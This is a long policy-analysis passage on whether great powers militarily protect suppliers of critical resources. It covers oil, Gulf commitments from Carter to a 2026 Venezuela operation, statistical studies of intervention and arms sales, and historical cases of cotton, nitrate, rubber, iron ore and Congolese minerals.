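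The commitment changed in 1980, after a revolution overthrew the shah of Iran and Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. In *State of the Union Address 1980*, Carter (1980) declared that the United States would repel an attempt by "any outside force" to control the Gulf, using military force if necessary. He said that the region held more than two-thirds of the world's exportable oil and that Soviet forces were now within 300 miles of the Indian Ocean.

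In the Carter Doctrine, Carter promised to defend American interests in the Gulf region but did not name any monarchy he would protect. His phrase "outside force" also left it unclear what the United States would do about a revolution, or an attack by one Gulf state on another. This was partly deliberate. In *Presidential Directive/NSC–63*, Carter ordered a regional approach rather than "drawing a line to protect specific countries". He also told officials not to insist on formal bases, because these could endanger relations with the host governments or their stability at home. The directive also aimed to reduce Western dependence on Gulf oil, which was one of the reasons for the commitment.

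To make the promise believable, the United States needed troops that could reach the Gulf. In March 1980 it created the Rapid Deployment Joint Task Force, which in 1983 became Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the region. The State Department's *Preface* to its papers on the period says some officials had wanted such a force for years. It also says that Carter and his advisers saw the region largely "through a Cold War lens", and that they acted because of the loss of Iran and the invasion of Afghanistan.

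Soviet rivalry therefore explains the timing of the commitment better than oil does, but it explains the choice of place less well. Carter also reaffirmed a 1959 agreement to help Pakistan, which had no oil to export, but it was outside control of the Gulf that he called a threat to vital American interests. Without the oil, the shah's fall and a Soviet army in Afghanistan would probably have led to a smaller commitment.

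### Escorting Kuwait's tankers, then fighting for Kuwait

During their war from 1980 to 1988, Iran and Iraq each attacked ships carrying the other's trade. Iran also attacked ships serving Kuwait, which was helping to finance Iraq. Kuwait asked both superpowers for help, and Moscow agreed to lease it three tankers. The Reagan administration then put eleven Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag, which allowed the US Navy to escort them.

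The escorts ran from July 1987 to September 1988. A mine damaged a tanker in the first convoy. In April 1988, after another mine nearly sank an American frigate, the navy destroyed two Iranian oil platforms and sank or crippled several Iranian vessels. The United States had gone from guarding ships to fighting Iran, though it had never promised to defend Kuwait itself.

Oil was plentiful at the time, its price had collapsed in 1986, and the world could have managed without much of Kuwait's supply. A shortage cannot explain Washington's decision to provide Kuwait with escorts, though fear of a future one may have played a part. The Soviet offer to Kuwait is a better explanation, since Washington had spent years trying to keep Moscow out of the Gulf. Kuwait obtained the escorts by exploiting the rivalry between the two powers.

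The war of 1990–91 is much stronger evidence that oil created the American commitment. About a week before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the American ambassador in Baghdad told Saddam Hussein that Washington took no position on his border dispute with Kuwait. The United States had no treaty with either Kuwait or Saudi Arabia. It nevertheless sent more than 500,000 troops and led the coalition that expelled the Iraqi army in early 1991.

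Rivalry with the Soviet Union had largely ended by the 1991 Gulf War, which Moscow voted at the United Nations to authorise. President George H. W. Bush spoke publicly of resisting aggression and restoring Kuwait's government, but he also warned that the United States imported nearly half its oil. At the start of his secret order to begin the war, he called access to Gulf oil and the security of friendly states there vital to American security. After seizing Kuwait, Iraq controlled about a fifth of the world's proved oil reserves, and its army stood on the Saudi border.

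Iraq's reasons for invading Kuwait were separate from Bush's reasons for responding. Goldberg agrees with the political scientist Emily Meierding that Iraq invaded more because of its debts than because of oil. Bush had motives besides oil, including Iraq's weapons programmes and the precedent that a successful conquest would set. But he probably would not have sent half a million soldiers if Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had not exported oil.

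After the war the United States signed agreements with Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates on bases, stored equipment and training, but none was a defence pact. The American commitment in the Gulf was backed by many troops but had little legal force, so the president could decide in each crisis what it meant.

### Fewer imports and a muted response

The United States remained the main protector of the Gulf monarchies even as its oil imports fell, which suggests that those imports did not drive the commitment. Net imports peaked at over 12 million barrels a day in 2005. By 2019, shale production had reduced them to just over 1 million, the lowest since 1958. Nearly three-quarters of Middle Eastern oil exports were by then going to Asia.

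Many people assumed that the Carter Doctrine covered events like the attack on Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq plant in September 2019. President Trump said that it "wasn't an attack on us", but that the United States would help the Saudis. According to Krane and Finley, the help consisted of 3,000 more troops in the Gulf and somewhat better air defences. Trump ordered no open strike on Iran, which American officials blamed for the attack, though unnamed officials later told reporters about a secret cyber operation. The head of the Saudi state oil company complained that a lack of international resolve might embolden the attackers.

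Krane and Finley think the perception of American self-sufficiency probably contributed to this restraint. They think the perception was partly mistaken, since American drivers still pay the world price. Other reasons for restraint were that Saudi Arabia restored its output within weeks, the market was well supplied, and Trump did not want another war in the Middle East.

The American response to an attack three months later suggests that the victims' nationality also mattered. In December 2019 a rocket killed an American contractor in Iraq. The United States bombed the Iranian-backed militia it held responsible and, as the violence escalated, killed Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most senior generals. It had not openly retaliated against Iran after the largest oil outage on record.

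### Was there a bargain at all?

In *Oilcraft*, the political scientist Robert Vitalis (2020) rejects the conventional view that the American military guarantees access to Gulf oil and that a special relationship with Saudi Arabia keeps the market stable. He told MESPI (2020), a Middle East studies website, that he had set out to debunk several myths, including the existence of a long-standing "oil for security" pact with Saudi Arabia and what he calls the "factitious" oil boycott of the 1970s.

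Vitalis's critics think he goes too far. Mogel (2023), reviewing the book in the *Energy Law Journal*, calls it "quirky" and complains of its long references to decades-old arguments. Mogel also cites a *Wall Street Journal* review that faulted him for reviving the discredited idea that Saudi oil mattered more to the American national interest than Israel did. These critics object to his sources and politics more than they offer evidence of a pact.

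In an essay on the book, Michael Keaney says he thinks the ruling class believed the myth itself rather than simply using it to fool the public. If so, oil could have caused the commitment even if the troops did nothing for the oil supply. The records of the 1940s and 1950s support Vitalis on the narrow question, since neither Roosevelt nor Truman wrote down an exchange of protection for oil. But Carter in 1980 and Bush in 1991 both gave oil as a reason for using force, and Bush did so in a secret order, where he had no need to persuade the public.

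### Was the protection necessary?

The political scientists Gholz and Press question whether the oil needed so much protection. They studied every major disruption since 1973 and identified four ways in which markets adapt, using resources such as spare production capacity and spare tankers. They think these adaptations can make up for almost all oil shocks. They argue that only a few events would overwhelm them and seriously harm the United States, and that it could respond to those from "over the horizon", keeping its forces outside the region until it needed them.

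Gholz and Press's argument depends heavily on how much spare capacity the oil industry has. Michael Levi, an energy analyst, objected that it had less than they supposed. They replied that the leading OPEC members deliberately keep some capacity idle so they can punish members who exceed their quotas, and that tanker companies can redirect their ships. Their argument has held up fairly well in the 2026 war with Iran. Six months into the fighting, Vaitheeswaran (2026) wrote in *Crude Calculations* that the war had caused the largest disruption of oil supplies in history, but that inflation-adjusted prices had stayed well below their past peaks.

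Even so, past disruptions don't fully settle whether the oil market could cope without American protection. American forces were in or near the Gulf during most of them and may have prevented worse ones. An Iraqi conquest of Saudi Arabia in 1990 would have been much harder to absorb than any shock that actually occurred, and nobody knows how the market would have coped.

The case against the commitment is stronger if it was very expensive. Roger Stern (2010), in *United States cost of military force projection in the Persian Gulf, 1976-2007*, divided the American military budget among regions according to which ones the navy's aircraft carriers served. The navy had kept at least one carrier in the Gulf since 1990. Stern estimated that this took eight carriers, because the others were travelling, training or under repair, so the Gulf occupied more than half of a fleet of eleven to fifteen.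 *Time* gives his total as $6.8 trillion for 1976 to 2007, or over $200 billion a year.

Stern's method shows how much of the military the Gulf mission occupied. Giving up the mission might have saved less than those forces cost, because the United States could have kept many of the same ships for use elsewhere. Delucchi and Murphy (2008) addressed the savings more directly in *US military expenditures to protect the use of Persian Gulf oil*, asking how much Washington would cut its Gulf commitment if American road transport used no oil.

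Delucchi estimated in *The Cost of Protecting Oil in the Persian Gulf*, published in Resources, that the United States would spend up to $10 billion a year less on wars if the Middle East had no oil. That estimate excludes peacetime forces, so it is not directly comparable with Stern's figure. In a 2016 book chapter, Gholz compared a case in which the United States stopped planning to fight in the Gulf but kept enough forces for two regional wars with one in which it also cut those forces. The savings were relatively small compared with the whole defence budget. The relevant cost for deciding whether to stay is the one the United States would avoid by leaving, which is probably far below $200 billion a year.

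### Venezuela in 2026

On 3 January 2026, American forces attacked Caracas, captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York to stand trial. Trump said the United States would run the country until a "proper transition can take place", according to OPB's *Trump says ‘we are going to run the country now’* (2026).

Trump talked openly about oil. He said large American companies would go into Venezuela, spend billions of dollars on its broken oil infrastructure and "start making money for the country" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Says US to ‘Run Venezuela’ for Now*, 2026). He also planned to sell seized oil (Michigan Public, *Trump says U.S. will 'run' Venezuela and sell seized oil*, 2026). No American president had spoken so plainly about profiting from oil during a Gulf crisis.

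Trump also gave reasons other than oil for acting in Venezuela. In *Statement on U.S. Action in Venezuela*, Trump (2026) held Maduro, whom American prosecutors had charged with drug trafficking in 2020, responsible for drugs entering the United States. Trump also invoked the Monroe Doctrine, the nineteenth-century policy of keeping outside powers out of the Americas, and said that nobody would question American dominance of the hemisphere again. Maduro's government was close to China, Russia and Iran, so keeping outside powers out is at least as plausible a motive as oil.

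Dependence is the least convincing explanation. The United States was the world's largest oil producer and had been restricting purchases of Venezuelan oil for years, so it was not desperately vulnerable, which is when Kelanic's theory expects great powers to seize foreign oil. Commercial gain, or a wish to keep the oil from rivals, would fit the facts better. Plentiful oil at home may even have made the operation easier to contemplate, because Trump could attack an oil exporter without a jump in petrol prices. Krane and Finley had noted in 2019 that shale gave Washington the same freedom to sanction Iran and Venezuela at the same time.

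## Do states intervene, arm and ally for resources?

Statistical studies give fairly good evidence that oil made foreign intervention and arms sales more likely in the second half of the twentieth century. There is also decent evidence that trade led to alliances, but it covers trade in all goods. There is very little evidence that states went to war to conquer oilfields. These actions involve very different levels of commitment. For example, a state can intervene in a war without having made any promises to another country.

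### Joining other countries' civil wars

Bove, Gleditsch and Sekeris (2016), in *Oil Above Water*, asked why outside states join civil wars. They began with an economic model of a government, the rebels fighting it, and a foreign state that might help it. The country produces oil, but production stops if the war continues. The government chooses the size of its army, the foreign state decides how many troops to add, and the rebels then decide whether to keep fighting. If there are enough troops to deter the rebels, oil production resumes. This lowers the world oil price, which benefits importers. The foreign state intervenes if its gain from restored production exceeds the cost of its troops.

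The model predicts more intervention when the country at war has a lot of oil, because losing its output raises the world price more. It also predicts more intervention when few countries produce oil. If all producers have the same costs, losing one of three raises the price by 1/12 of the gap between the production cost and the highest price anyone would pay, while losing one of ten raises it by only 1/110. States that import more oil should also be more willing to intervene, since they gain more when the price falls.

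The paper tests these predictions by pairing 69 countries that had civil wars between 1945 and 1999 with 202 states that could have intervened. The data have one observation per pair for each year of the war, about 69,000 in total, and the analysis controls for distance, military strength, ethnic ties, type of government and the Cold War.

The results broadly matched the model. Countries with larger oil reserves attracted more intervention, and so did countries with more exploratory wells. New discoveries made no detectable difference. Net oil importers intervened more than net exporters.

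Intervention was also more likely when a few countries dominated oil exports, but this is the least certain of the three findings. The measure of concentration has one value for each year, and the models that use it start in 1984, so the finding rests on about 16 different values. It is also hard to judge how much more likely intervention was, because the paper reports only a coefficient.

The other coefficients are easier to convert into probabilities. The table below uses their model for 1984 to 1999 and starts from an invented 1-in-1,000 annual chance of intervention.

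| Change | New yearly chance of intervention |
|---|---|
| The country at war has ten times the oil reserves | 1.3 in 1,000 |
| The outside state's net oil imports are 1.7 million barrels a day higher | 1.9 in 1,000 |
| The outside state is a major power | 6.4 in 1,000 |
| The outside state's leadership has ethnic ties to the group in power | 7.8 in 1,000 |

For most pairs of countries, oil matters less than ethnic ties or being a major power. Its effect is large only at the extremes, since some countries have thousands of times the reserves of others and the biggest importers buy many millions of barrels a day.

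Some of the examples in *Oil Above Water* are weaker than its statistics. The paper contrasts Chad, where France intervened repeatedly, with Niger, where it did not, and says that Niger has no natural resources. But Niger has mined uranium for French reactors since the 1970s, so the lack of French intervention there is evidence against a general resource motive. The paper also says that Britain intervened in Nigeria's civil war in the 1960s but stayed out of Sierra Leone's, which began in 1991. British troops did go to Sierra Leone in 2000, the year after the paper's data end.

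### Where "100 times" comes from

The Independent's coverage of the research, *Intervention in civil wars 'far more likely in oil-rich nations'*, gave a much more striking number, reporting that foreign intervention is 100 times more likely when the country at war has high oil reserves than when it has none.

Bove and his co-authors estimate that the largest net oil importer is about 100 times as likely to intervene in a war in the country with the most valuable oil reserves as a major oil exporter is to intervene in a war in a country without oil. The figure comes from a graph that varies both the value of the reserves and the potential intervener's oil trade balance at the same time, each from the lowest value in the data to the highest.

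Two of the researchers described the comparison correctly in an article for The Global Observatory, but the newspaper left out the intervening state's own need for oil. Peace Science Digest's *Fueling Conflict* exaggerated the claim further, saying that nations are 100 times more likely to go to war when there is oil, although the research did not cover wars between states. The third researcher, Gleditsch (2015), put the difference at "over 100 per cent" in *Oil and Military Intervention*, which would mean only a little more than double. His article is a translation from Norwegian, and the figure is probably a slip.

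Even the correct version is easy to misread. The number covers only 16 years, not the whole period since 1945, because the study had oil trade balances only from 1984. It also multiplies a very small chance. An increase from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200 is a hundredfold, but the outside state would still stay out in 199 years of every 200.

### Which side outsiders take

In the model, the foreign state always helps the government, but the data also count interventions on the rebels' side, which do not protect the government.

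Findley and Marineau (2015), in *Lootable resources and third-party intervention into civil wars*, studied which side outsiders support. Lootable resources are those that small groups can extract and carry off without much equipment, such as diamonds from riverbeds. Findley and Marineau expected outsiders to be more likely to back the rebels, and less likely to back the government, where rebels could get at such resources. An outsider could share in the extraction, and the income would improve the rebels' chances of winning.

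They tested this with a statistical model designed for rare events and another that allows for wars no outsider would ever join. Both models supported the argument, as did their case studies. The causation could partly run the other way, since a foreign patron may enable rebels to capture a diamond field. Even so, the findings suggest that foreign states support whoever can offer access to a valuable resource, and that they may help a government's enemies if the government loses control of its mines.

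### Arming the countries that have oil

A state can also help a supplier without fighting, by sending it weapons. *Global arms trade and oil dependence*, by Bove, Deiana and Nisticò, studies transfers of major weapons between pairs of countries from 1962 to 1999. It values the weapons by what they would cost to produce instead of the price paid, so that gifts count too. It then tests whether oil helps explain the transfers after accounting for the countries' size, distance, alliances and voting at the United Nations.

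Countries sent more weapons to partners that sold them more oil. The paper estimates that a rise of one standard deviation in net oil imports from a partner increased arms transfers to it by 21%, or by at least 8% in the strictest tests. Both figures look too high. They seem to come from scaling down the effect of a huge rise in imports, ten million tonnes, in proportion, but effects in this kind of model compound. The coefficients and standard deviation in the paper's tables imply increases of about 8% and 5%.

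Oil importers also armed oil-rich countries more than their own oil purchases from those countries would explain. They sent 56% more weapons to countries that had discovered new oil that year. With total reserves as the measure instead of discoveries, the effect was clear only for countries in the top 5%, and it was larger still for the top 1%. This makes sense if importers worry about the world oil price as well as their own suppliers.

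The authors tested eight kinds of machinery and found no sign that oil importers sold more of them to oil-rich countries. They sold somewhat fewer office machines and computers. This suggests that the arms result doesn't simply reflect oil states having more money to spend on everything. The result also held when the authors left out the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Iran, although the estimate for direct oil purchases became much less certain. Another test, which they advise treating with caution, weakened the result for oil-rich countries in general. It suggested that an importer's need for oil affects whether it sends them arms, but not how much it sends.

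*Guns and oil*, a study of the arms trade between 1989 and 1999, also found a strong association between trade in arms and trade in crude oil. It attributes the pattern to an arrangement in which Western countries supplied weapons to the Gulf in return for steady, fairly cheap oil, with the price kept within a target range. The trade figures are consistent with this explanation, but they would look much the same if sellers just wanted stable, friendly states in the region.

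Selling weapons also earns money and keeps the seller's arms factories busy. These studies show that importers cared about the security of oil producers, but not that importers would have fought for them.

### Trade and alliances

The statistical evidence on alliances concerns trade as a whole. In *Trade and asymmetric alliances*, the political scientist Benjamin Fordham found that trade between a major power and a minor one made an alliance more likely to form and less likely to end, but he found no evidence that forming an alliance increased trade.

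The finding about how alliances end implies that a protector whose trade moves elsewhere becomes more likely to let an alliance lapse. But total trade includes the major power's exports as well as its imports. A great power may want to protect a good customer as much as a supplier it depends on, and Fordham's result doesn't separate the two.

Evidence on the use of force is similar. According to a review from the US National Defense University's press (NDU Press 2014) of political scientist Aysegul Aydin's book on why states intervene in armed conflicts, her statistics strongly suggest that they do so to protect trade and foreign investment. She also found that they want to keep land and sea routes open, which benefits other countries too.

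### Wars for oil and wars involving oil

Meierding (2020), in *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars*, argues that states almost never invade their neighbours for oil, because invasion is nearly always too expensive and risky, and buying the oil is usually much cheaper. The invasion may wreck the wells. The invader must then hold down a hostile population, withstand the reaction of other states, and find companies willing to invest in stolen oilfields.

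Meierding's argument depends on a narrow definition of an oil war. In *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, the conclusion of her book *The Oil Wars Myth*, she separates "classic oil wars", which a state starts mainly to seize oil, from lesser kinds of conflict. Oil spats are minor clashes over disputed deposits. Oil campaigns are attacks on oilfields within a war that began for other reasons, and she includes Japan's seizure of the Dutch East Indies among them. She calls Iraq's invasion of Kuwait an oil gambit, because Iraq took oil to serve a wider political aim.

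Part of this dispute is about labels. Kelanic treats Japan's 1941 attack as a war for oil, while Meierding stresses that Japan was already fighting in China and needed the oil to continue. Both agree that Japan conquered oilfields for their oil. They disagree about whether oil was the reason for the war as a whole, a distinction that would matter little to a small producer facing invasion.

In 2013 Jeff Colgan, another political scientist, linked between a quarter and a half of the wars between states since 1973 to oil. That looks like the opposite conclusion, but only one of the eight routes he described is the conquest of oil reserves. Oil income can keep an aggressive leader in power and pay for military ventures abroad. It can also finance rebels in other countries. Civil wars in oil states can spread across borders, and states may fight to stop a rival from dominating the oil market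 or to control pipelines and shipping lanes. Colgan also argued that the presence of foreign oil workers helps extremists recruit, and that importers who want to please a producer are reluctant to join others in restraining it.

Meierding and Colgan can both be right because Meierding classifies wars by what the attacker wanted, while Colgan includes any war to which oil contributed. Iraq had several motives for invading Kuwait, so Meierding does not count that war as a classic oil war. Colgan can still count it as oil-related, since the United States fought partly to keep Iraq from dominating the oil market. The studies of intervention and arms sales instead measure what outsiders do when an oil producer is in danger. A state that would never invade a country for its oil may still arm it or send troops to prop up its government.

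### Does protection explain why conquest is rare?

Protection may be one reason states so seldom try to seize oil. Battiston, Bizzarri and Franceschin (2025), in *Third-party interest, resource value, and the likelihood of conflict*, modelled a country that owns a resource, an aggressor that might attack it, and a powerful third party that wants to keep its access. In their model, a more valuable resource makes an attack more tempting but also gives the third party more reason to intervene.

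In the simplest version, the chance of war is

x × (1 − x)

Here x is the chance that the aggressor finds the resource worth the cost of a war. It is also the chance that the third party finds it worth the cost of intervening, because both face the same range of costs in the model. War breaks out only if the aggressor wants to attack and the third party would stay out.

If x is 10%, the chance of war is only 9%, because the resource is hardly worth fighting over. The chance peaks at 25% when x is 50%, because the resource may be valuable enough to attract an aggressor but not valuable enough to guarantee that the third party will defend it. When x is 90%, the chance falls back to 9%, because the aggressor would almost certainly like to attack but expects the third party to stop it.

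A companion paper, *Third parties and the non-monotonicity of the resource curse* (Battiston, Bizzarri and Franceschin, 2024), tested this idea on 115 countries between 1946 and 1999. It compared the value of each country's oil with the share of years in which the country had an armed conflict, either a civil war or a war with another state. Among countries that had American troops in 1950, or lay within 1,000 kilometres of a country that did, conflict first rose with the value of oil and then fell, as the model predicts. The same pattern appeared among countries that imported American arms in 1950.

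This is suggestive, but the turning point is nearly three standard deviations above the average oil value, so the fall in conflict depends on a handful of extremely oil-rich states, mostly in the Middle East. A second test, meant to address this problem, used the volume of sedimentary rock, where oil forms, and found a similar pattern with an earlier turning point. But that measure is only weakly correlated with the value of a country's oil. The model also implies that conflict should keep rising with oil value in countries far from American troops, where nobody would deter an attacker, but the oil data show no clear relation there.

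Countries with more valuable oil were also more likely to have American troops in or near them in 1950. This is the closest any result in these studies comes to showing that a resource attracts military protection. However, the oil values are from 2014, and the United States could not have placed troops in 1950 to guard oil that nobody had yet found.

Meierding and Battiston's group therefore explain the rarity of oil conquest differently, which matters for any supplier that might lose its protector. If conquest is rare because it doesn't pay, the supplier will probably be safe from invasion without the protector. If it is rare because great powers deter it, the supplier could be attacked once they leave. The evidence isn't good enough to settle this, partly because the richest oil states have seldom been without a protector.

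### What the numbers cannot settle

Much of the world's oil lies near important sea routes and in a region where the United States and the Soviet Union competed for allies. Statistical controls for distance and the Cold War account for only part of this overlap.

The large samples also contain fewer independent cases than their size suggests. The Global Observatory article reports 344 armed interventions in civil wars between 1945 and 1999, and many of them were in the same wars. A few major powers account for a large share of military activity abroad, so the results depend heavily on how those governments behave.

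The data in all the main studies of intervention and arms sales end in 1999, and some of the patterns they found no longer hold. In an article published on 4 March 2015, Gleditsch wrote that most major oil producers, including the countries around the Persian Gulf, had never intervened in civil wars. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had already joined the air campaign in Libya in 2011, and Saudi Arabia began bombing Yemen three weeks after the article appeared. By then, rich oil exporters had modern air forces, and their reasons for using them had little to do with the price of oil.

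None of these studies measures chips or any other part of the AI computing supply chain. In the intervention model, outsiders are more willing to intervene when supply is concentrated, which would suggest more protection for chip-producing states than for oil states. But the model assumes more than two producers, while the most advanced chips come almost entirely from one company. It also assumes that foreign troops can stop the fighting and restore production.

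## What happened to suppliers when their resource could be replaced?

Cotton, nitrate and rubber show what happens to suppliers when their product becomes replaceable, because buyers found at least partial substitutes for each. Oil cannot show this, because importers have never stopped needing it. The iron ore that passed through Norway and the uranium and cobalt of the Congo are useful cases because foreign troops did come to both countries, though some of those in Norway came as invaders.

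### Cotton and the Confederacy

Leaders of the southern states that left the American Union in 1861 thought Britain's need for cotton would force it to recognise their independence and press the Union to make peace. By the late 1850s the United States supplied 75 to 80% of Britain's raw cotton, most of it from the lower South, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Abraham Lincoln's war on King Cotton*. Southern planters held back their crop in 1861, before the Union's naval blockade was tight enough to stop exports.

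The South had chosen a bad year to withhold its cotton. The 1860 harvest had been so large that British warehouses stayed full throughout 1861, according to a Macmillan history textbook. The shortage began in 1862, and by the end of that year half a million people in Lancashire, the centre of the British cotton industry, were living on relief, according to American Heritage's *South's Mighty Gamble King Cotton*. Britain came close to recognising the Confederacy that autumn, as Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Union and Confederate Diplomacy During the Civil War* recounts. But the British cabinet decided to wait after the Union turned back a Confederate invasion of Maryland in September.

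Historians disagree about how well Britain replaced the cotton. The Macmillan textbook stresses new sources in India and Egypt, and Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, found that British firms developed new technology to make better use of the lower-quality Indian crop. Powell (2021), in *British cotton and the American Civil War*, thinks the gap was too large to fill. America had grown two-thirds of the world's cotton, and from 1862 to 1864 British mills spun only 36% of the yarn the market needed. If Powell is right, the Confederates correctly judged how much Britain needed their cotton, but Britain still stayed out of the war when it couldn't replace it.

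Britain had good reasons to stay out of the war. The Union had warned that recognising the Confederacy would mean war, and Canada was exposed to invasion. Britain was also buying American grain and selling the Union weapons. The historian in *How British cotton affected America's Civil War* (Powell, 2021) adds that most people in Britain probably favoured the Union, although many disliked both sides, the South mainly because of slavery. After Lincoln declared slaves in Confederate territory free in January 1863, helping the Confederacy would have meant fighting against abolition.

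An opinion article in Ketagalan Media (2026) compares the Confederacy's position with Taiwan's, but notes that the Confederacy withheld its cotton on purpose while Taiwan still sells its chips. That difference probably mattered little in 1862, since the Union blockade would have cut off most of the cotton anyway. American growers regained their old share of the British market by the late 1870s, long after the Confederacy had lost the war.

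### Chile and nitrate

Nitrate is a salt used in fertiliser and explosives, and the only large deposits were in the Atacama Desert on South America's Pacific coast. Peru and Bolivia owned much of the desert. After they tried to control the British and Chilean companies mining there, Chile defeated both countries in a war from 1879 to 1883 and annexed the deposits. By the 1890s, Chile supplied almost four-fifths of the nitrogen the world used, according to *Nitrate* (Bastias Saavedra, 2014).

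The great powers fought over Chile's nitrate shipments in the First World War, but none promised to defend Chile, which was neutral. A German squadron off the coast interrupted exports in late 1914 until the Royal Navy sank it near the Falkland Islands in December. Britain could then buy nitrate for its own explosives and keep it from Germany, which had taken a third of Chile's exports in 1913 and took none from 1915. Exports to other countries grew enough to bring the total to a record of almost 3 million tons in 1916.

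The search for a substitute began well before the war. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that Chile's nitrate deposits would run out, and the first plant to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air opened in Germany in 1913. The British blockade gave Germany an urgent reason to build more. Bastias Saavedra cites a view that without synthetic nitrogen Germany would have run short of munitions and lost the war by 1915.

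Other countries took longer to switch. In 1925 Chile still produced about 2.5 million tonnes of nitrate, which sold for about $45 a tonne. By 1934 it produced about 800,000 tonnes at $19 a tonne, so the value of its output had fallen by more than 85%. The Great Depression caused part of that fall, and the industry had partly recovered by the Second World War. American imports of Chilean nitrate rose from 600,000 tons in 1941 to 900,000 in 1942, and the American government negotiated the price and quantity each year with Chile's nitrate sales company, as *Fertilizer for Victory* describes.

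Chile had no defence pact while much of the world depended on its nitrate. It got one only in 1947, when it signed the Rio Treaty with the United States and most of Latin America. By then nitrate had lost most of its military importance, and few countries depended on Chile for it.

### Rubber before and after synthetics

The United States imported almost all its rubber from British, Dutch and French colonies in Southeast Asia. *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field, 2025) reports that Japan conquered most of the plantations in early 1942 and cut off 97% of the American supply. Tyres used 70% of the rubber, and no other material would work in them. The African and Latin American sources still open to the Allies produced only enough rubber in a year to supply the United States for about two weeks.

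Americans had foreseen this. In 1930 Dwight Eisenhower, then an army major, recommended subsidising 400,000 acres of guayule, a desert shrub that yields rubber, but the government did not act on his report. A decade later, Time's *Rubber ersatz home grown* warned that the country might have to fight to keep its trade routes to the East open, because it could not yet make synthetic rubber in quantity. Time's *Production synthetics for tires*, however, reported a forecast that factories could mass-produce synthetics within two years and that even a Japanese embargo would cause no serious shortage.

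Field puts much of the blame for the shortage on Jesse Jones, the official who controlled federal lending. Jones refused to pay higher prices for a larger stockpile, and in February 1941 he cancelled a plan for synthetic rubber plants, arguing that the stockpile would last three years. He also knew that the growers feared competition, and told Roosevelt in 1940 that they were anxious to sell their rubber and unenthusiastic about American synthetic plants.

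The United States gave no public guarantee to the colonies that grew its rubber. It moved its Pacific fleet to Hawaii in 1940, partly to deter Japan from advancing south, but Roosevelt did not privately assure Britain of armed support until days before Japan attacked. By then he had reasons besides rubber to resist Japan, including its war in China and its alliance with Germany.

American factories produced about 1.34 million long tons of synthetic rubber during the war. Field estimates that the plants cost just over $2 billion to build and run, about as much as the atomic bomb programme, and that stockpiling the same amount of natural rubber would have cost $780 million. The stockpile estimate is probably too low, because he assumes the price would have stayed at 20 cents a pound even as the United States bought an extra amount larger than its total imports in 1941.

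Synthetic rubber also did not fully replace natural rubber. Manufacturers had to blend the two in almost every product, and by the end of 1944 American stocks of natural rubber had fallen to less than a sixth of what the country had used in 1939.

Britain continued to protect Malaya, one of the main rubber producers, after the war. It fought a communist insurgency there from 1948 to 1960 and signed a defence agreement with Malaya when it became independent in 1957. Malayan rubber still earned Britain badly needed dollars, but Britain also wanted to contain communism and keep its base at Singapore. The substitute evidently did not remove Britain's reasons for protecting Malaya.

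### The ore route through Norway

Before the Second World War, Germany could mine only about a quarter of the iron ore it used. Mines in northern Sweden supplied much of the rest. *Swedish iron ore during World War II*, an online encyclopedia article, reports that Sweden and Norway supplied 11.55 million of the 15 million tons Germany consumed in 1940, although that figure is probably rough. Ships carried the ore across the Baltic for most of the year. When the northern Baltic froze, trains took it to Narvik, an ice-free port in Norway.

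The Allies were the first to plan a military operation over the ore. According to Military Wiki's *Operation Weserübung's effects on Sweden*, they intended to land in Norway on 12 March 1940 and go on to capture the Swedish mines, unless they met serious resistance. Their public reason was to help Finland, which the Soviet Union had attacked. Finland sued for peace on the day of the planned landing, so the Allies gave up the landing and laid mines in Norwegian waters on 8 April. German troops, whose invasion was already under way, landed the next morning.

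Germany at first preferred a neutral Scandinavia because neutral countries would keep selling it ore, according to the University of Washington's *The Race for Northern Europe*. It changed course partly because it feared that the Allies would get there first. Its aims also included naval bases and fisheries, according to HistoryNet, and the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German invasion of Norway* notes that the conquest gave German submarines access to the North Atlantic.

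British, French and Polish troops came to Norway's aid but withdrew in June, as Germany was defeating France. Sweden, which owned the mines, stayed neutral and sold Germany ore for most of the war. Norway had the port but little of the ore, so it was exposed to attack and had little to bargain with. Germany began to depend less on the route later that year, after its conquest of France gave it the iron mines of Lorraine.

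### Uranium and cobalt in the Congo

Most of the uranium for the first American atomic bombs came from a single mine, Shinkolobwe, in the Katanga province of the Belgian Congo. Its ore was far richer than any other then known. In 1944 Belgium agreed to give the United States and Britain first claim on the uranium, while remaining responsible for the colony's defence. Over the next fifteen years the Americans developed large supplies at home, in Canada and in South Africa. Shinkolobwe closed in 1960, the year the Congo became independent.

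Foreign powers kept intervening in Katanga, which also produced copper and cobalt, but not always on the same side. Belgium backed the province when it tried to secede in 1960, while the United States supported the United Nations force that ended the secession in 1963. *The Second Shaban War* (Odom, 1989) describes access to minerals as a steady aim of Western policy in the Congo. Both governments may have shared that aim, but it cannot explain why they disagreed about who should control the mines.

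In March 1977 about 2,000 exiles from the province, by then called Shaba, invaded it from Angola on bicycles. The army of Zaire, as the Congo had been renamed, offered little resistance. Morocco sent troops, with help from France and Belgium. The United States sent only non-lethal equipment. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* set out the arguments that American officials would give Congress. These concerned Zaire's territory and American influence in Africa, with no reference to minerals.

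The exiles returned in May 1978 and captured the mining town of Kolwezi, where about 3,000 foreigners lived. After some of the foreigners were massacred, France and Belgium flew in about 1,900 paratroopers with the help of American transport planes. France wanted to restore order in the province, while Belgium wanted only to rescue people. The two forces had planned separately and began to coordinate only after shooting at each other. Murray (1978) reported in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security Affairs* that officials in Washington were still debating whether Zaire was mainly a problem for Europeans and Africans.

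Zaire produced 57% of the non-communist world's cobalt in 1979, and jet engines needed the metal. Even so, in *Zaire* (1980), CIA analysts were "not greatly alarmed" about losing access to the country's minerals, because any government there would need the export income. They did expect a long stoppage to cause serious trouble for industry within a year. They also worried that if an anti-Western regime replaced President Mobutu Sese Seko, other governments would conclude that the United States could not protect its friends.

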